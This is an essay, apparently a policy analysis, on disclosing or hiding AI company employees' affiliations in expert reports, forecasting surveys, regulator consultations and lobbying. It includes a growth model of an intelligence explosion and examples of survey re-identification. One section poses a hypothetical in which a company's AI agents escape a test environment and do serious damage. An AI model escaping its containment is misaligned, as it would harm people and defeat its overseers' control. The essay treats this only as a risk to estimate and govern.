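The IETF benefits from leaving employers visible, as a dispute in 2013 shows. After Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, a participant asked the IETF's sister research organisation to remove Kevin Igoe, a National Security Agency employee, as co-chair of its cryptography group. The organisation's chair declined. Participants could argue openly about the decision because they knew where Igoe worked. Someone reading an account of a meeting held under the Chatham House Rule would not have known that an intelligence agency's employee had helped to run it.

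### Company staff in official expert reports

Governments have been inconsistent in what they publish about participants. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, thanks eight expert reviewers by name and states that it doesn't represent their views. It doesn't list their employers, so readers can't tell from the paper that one of them, William Isaac, worked at Google DeepMind.

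Companies have no formal power over the text of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of its advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy. Company staff have had a smaller role as reviewers. The first full edition, in January 2025, thanked its industry reviewers by company name, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and didn't name the employees who had commented. Readers of that edition could see which companies might have influenced the text, but they couldn't distinguish the employees' own views from their companies'.

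### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Senior company scientists can also co-author research with people who have no stake in the business. On 28 September 2026, 22 authors published a paper arguing that governments should prepare for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research compress years of progress into months or less. They included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, along with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and several academics.

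Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out a simple model. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective amount of research labour. Quality then grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, better software also means proportionally more labour, so *E* rises in step with *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and progress speeds up if λ is greater than β.

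Averaging published estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after roughly a year and a half progress is ten times faster than today's. This ignores possible shortages of computing power and data. The estimates are also very uncertain. For two of the three research fields behind them, the 90 per cent range for λ/β includes values below 1, which would mean no acceleration.

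Anyone who knows some mathematics can check this argument without trusting the authors or their employers, which isn't true of a probability given without an argument, like Evan Hubinger's. The authors' affiliations matter more for the argument's inputs. The paper puts OpenAI's capacity at around 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day, enough to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if AI systems reach expert level. The method for this estimate comes from outside researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist is a co-author and presumably knows how accurate the figure is, but he might not be free to correct it if it were badly wrong.

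Press reports say that the authors took part in a personal capacity. The paper lists their institutions, but gives only the University of California, Berkeley, for Dawn Song. The Wall Street Journal reported that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, left out the disclaimer that the authors wrote as individuals, and described them to Axios readers as OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. A summary on the website of GovAI, a research centre that employs some of the contributors, worded the recommendations more firmly than the paper did. The paper says policymakers "should consider" several measures, including limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given time. The summary,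 *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among the ways to carry out an urgent priority.

InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη εποπτεία* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper and that Anthropic didn't answer. So the companies neither endorsed nor disowned a paper by some of their most senior scientists. Its proposals could affect these companies a good deal. For example, it suggests that governments consider requiring outside evaluation of AI systems before companies use them internally, and prepare ways to pause particular research workloads.

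The revised version, dated 27 October, thanks Ryan Greenblatt, among others, for feedback and conversations. By then OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers after a leak investigation in which, according to Mikita Balesni, Greenblatt was treated as a suspect. Feedback on a policy paper need not involve secrets, and the acknowledgement doesn't identify which authors spoke to him. But it is a reminder that work by company scientists normally draws on people like him.

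### Surveys and forecasting panels

A survey can hide names from readers, from other participants, or even from the people who run it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This anonymity lets them disagree with a famous professor without being named. Only nine of the 272 experts worked at frontier AI companies, so we could learn very little from separate results for them. If five of the nine had agreed with a statement, the true share among similar staff could plausibly be anything from about 20 to 85 per cent.

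The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel, LEAP, which repeatedly asks the same people for predictions so that the institute can eventually check their accuracy. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its members include technical staff at frontier companies, and the institute analyses views within and across professional groups. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey from August and September of that year, included 277 experts: 97 from think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 industry professionals.

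After its first three waves, the institute reported no systematic differences between these four groups. It also found that the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier companies did. This is some evidence that working in industry isn't enough to make people expect faster progress. However, "industry professionals" is a broader category than frontier company staff, and forecasts of progress are a poor guide to opinions about danger, since people who agree on when AI will do a researcher's job can still disagree about whether anyone will survive it.

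In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at companies, universities and non-profits, and 44 replied. The median respondent saw a 30 per cent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Everyone surveyed had chosen to work on this risk, and too few respondents came from any one company to compare its staff with the rest. There still seems to be no good comparison of frontier company staff with other experts.

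AIWI has designed a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about how their companies manage risk and handle concerns. It uses "verified entry points" to confirm that respondents work there. AIWI promises not to compare or rank the companies, which gives staff less reason to flatter their employer but also prevents readers of the published report from learning which company has the worst problem.

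Companies also survey their own staff, and sometimes rely heavily on the answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's claim that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show that it couldn't, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. That is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked the employees at random and they had all agreed with the claim, this result would occur about one time in twenty at a company where 17 per cent of staff disagreed. The employees were also answering their employer, which had a commercial interest in the model.

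### A regulator asks for an estimate

Suppose a regulator wants staff at one developer to estimate the chance that, within a year, the company's AI agents will break out of a test environment and do serious damage elsewhere. About 400 employees know enough to have a useful opinion. Eight of them monitor the agents and know far more than the rest.

The regulator could ask the company to send a delegate. The delegate can bring logs and explain them, and the regulator can hold the company to her answer. But a delegate who speaks for the company has good reason not to give a number, as the New York hearing showed.

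Staff would probably speak more frankly in a closed meeting. The regulator could invite a dozen staff from several companies and ask them awkward follow-up questions, which isn't possible in a survey. But staff from rival companies would hear the details, and two colleagues might each worry about what the other would repeat at work. Journalists may also be able to obtain the regulator's notes under freedom of information law unless an exemption applies.

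For an anonymous survey, an outside body could confirm where each person works, as organisers of joint letters do for anonymous signatures, and give them a single-use code. The regulator would see the answers and codes but no names. If the outside body destroyed its record of who had received which code, neither organisation could later work out who gave which answers.

Small teams are still at risk. Imagine that 240 people respond, including five of the eight monitors. The regulator reports an average estimate of 6 per cent for the whole company and withholds the monitors' average because the group is so small. It also reports 5.5 per cent for the other 235 people, which looks harmless. But anyone can now work out the missing figure:

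(240 × 6 − 235 × 5.5) ÷ 5 = 29.5 per cent

Executives would then know that the monitoring team thinks the risk is about five times as high as everyone else does, and they would have only eight people to suspect. Publishing only a company-wide median would protect the team but hide the survey's most important result. The regulator could instead publish one combined figure for the monitoring teams of several companies and use the separate figures only in its own supervision.

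Anonymous estimates can still be checked if they concern an event that will visibly happen or not. One standard method scores each forecast by squaring its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an incident occurs, the monitors' 30 per cent scores 0.49 and a colleague's 5 per cent scores 0.90. If nothing happens, the scores are 0.09 and 0.0025. One year's scores are weak evidence, but after twenty such questions the regulator would have a fair idea of which groups to listen to, without knowing who is in them.

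| | Company delegate | Closed meeting | Anonymous verified survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Low | Higher, but less so if colleagues attend | Highest, if staff trust the verifier |
| Checkability | Regulator can demand evidence and hold the company to its answer | Follow-up questions in the room; outsiders can check nothing | No follow-up, but later events test the forecasts |
| Exposure of secrets | Low, because the company controls it | High if rivals attend | Low for numbers, higher for written comments |
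| Risk of identification in a team of eight | Certain, but she gives the company's view | Certain inside the room, possible outside | Low, unless published figures isolate the team |

The regulator would do best to run the survey before talking to the delegate. If staff say 6 per cent, the monitors say 30 per cent and the delegate says the risk is negligible, the regulator can ask her to explain the difference, using the combined figure for several companies to avoid exposing her colleagues.

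### Lobbying without a name

Hiding who said something also makes lobbying easier. A policy director who tells a closed meeting that "people working on this think regulation would be premature" may be repeating her company's official position, but the meeting's report would present it as one expert's opinion.

People make this accusation even when the speaker is known. In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic published a speech about his fear of the technology his company was building. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". That may have been unfair to Clark, but readers could judge the accusation by looking up his job and his company's record on regulation, which they can't do when a participant is unnamed.

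Organisers can reduce the problem by having people declare their interests anonymously. A survey could ask respondents whether they lobby for their employer, hold shares in it or discussed their answers with it, and report the results with and without those who said yes. Meeting organisers could announce, for example, that twelve of forty guests worked for frontier developers and that three of the twelve were lobbyists. They should get everyone's agreement first, because the Chatham House Rule forbids revealing any participant's affiliation and a count can identify someone at a small event.

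Nearly everyone at a frontier developer holds equity, so asking participants whether they own shares would separate staff from outsiders but hardly distinguish between members of staff. It is more useful to ask whether a participant's job is to influence policy, and whether her employer suggested or approved what she said. The answers depend on her honesty, because the outside body can confirm that she works at the company but not that nobody there told her what to answer.
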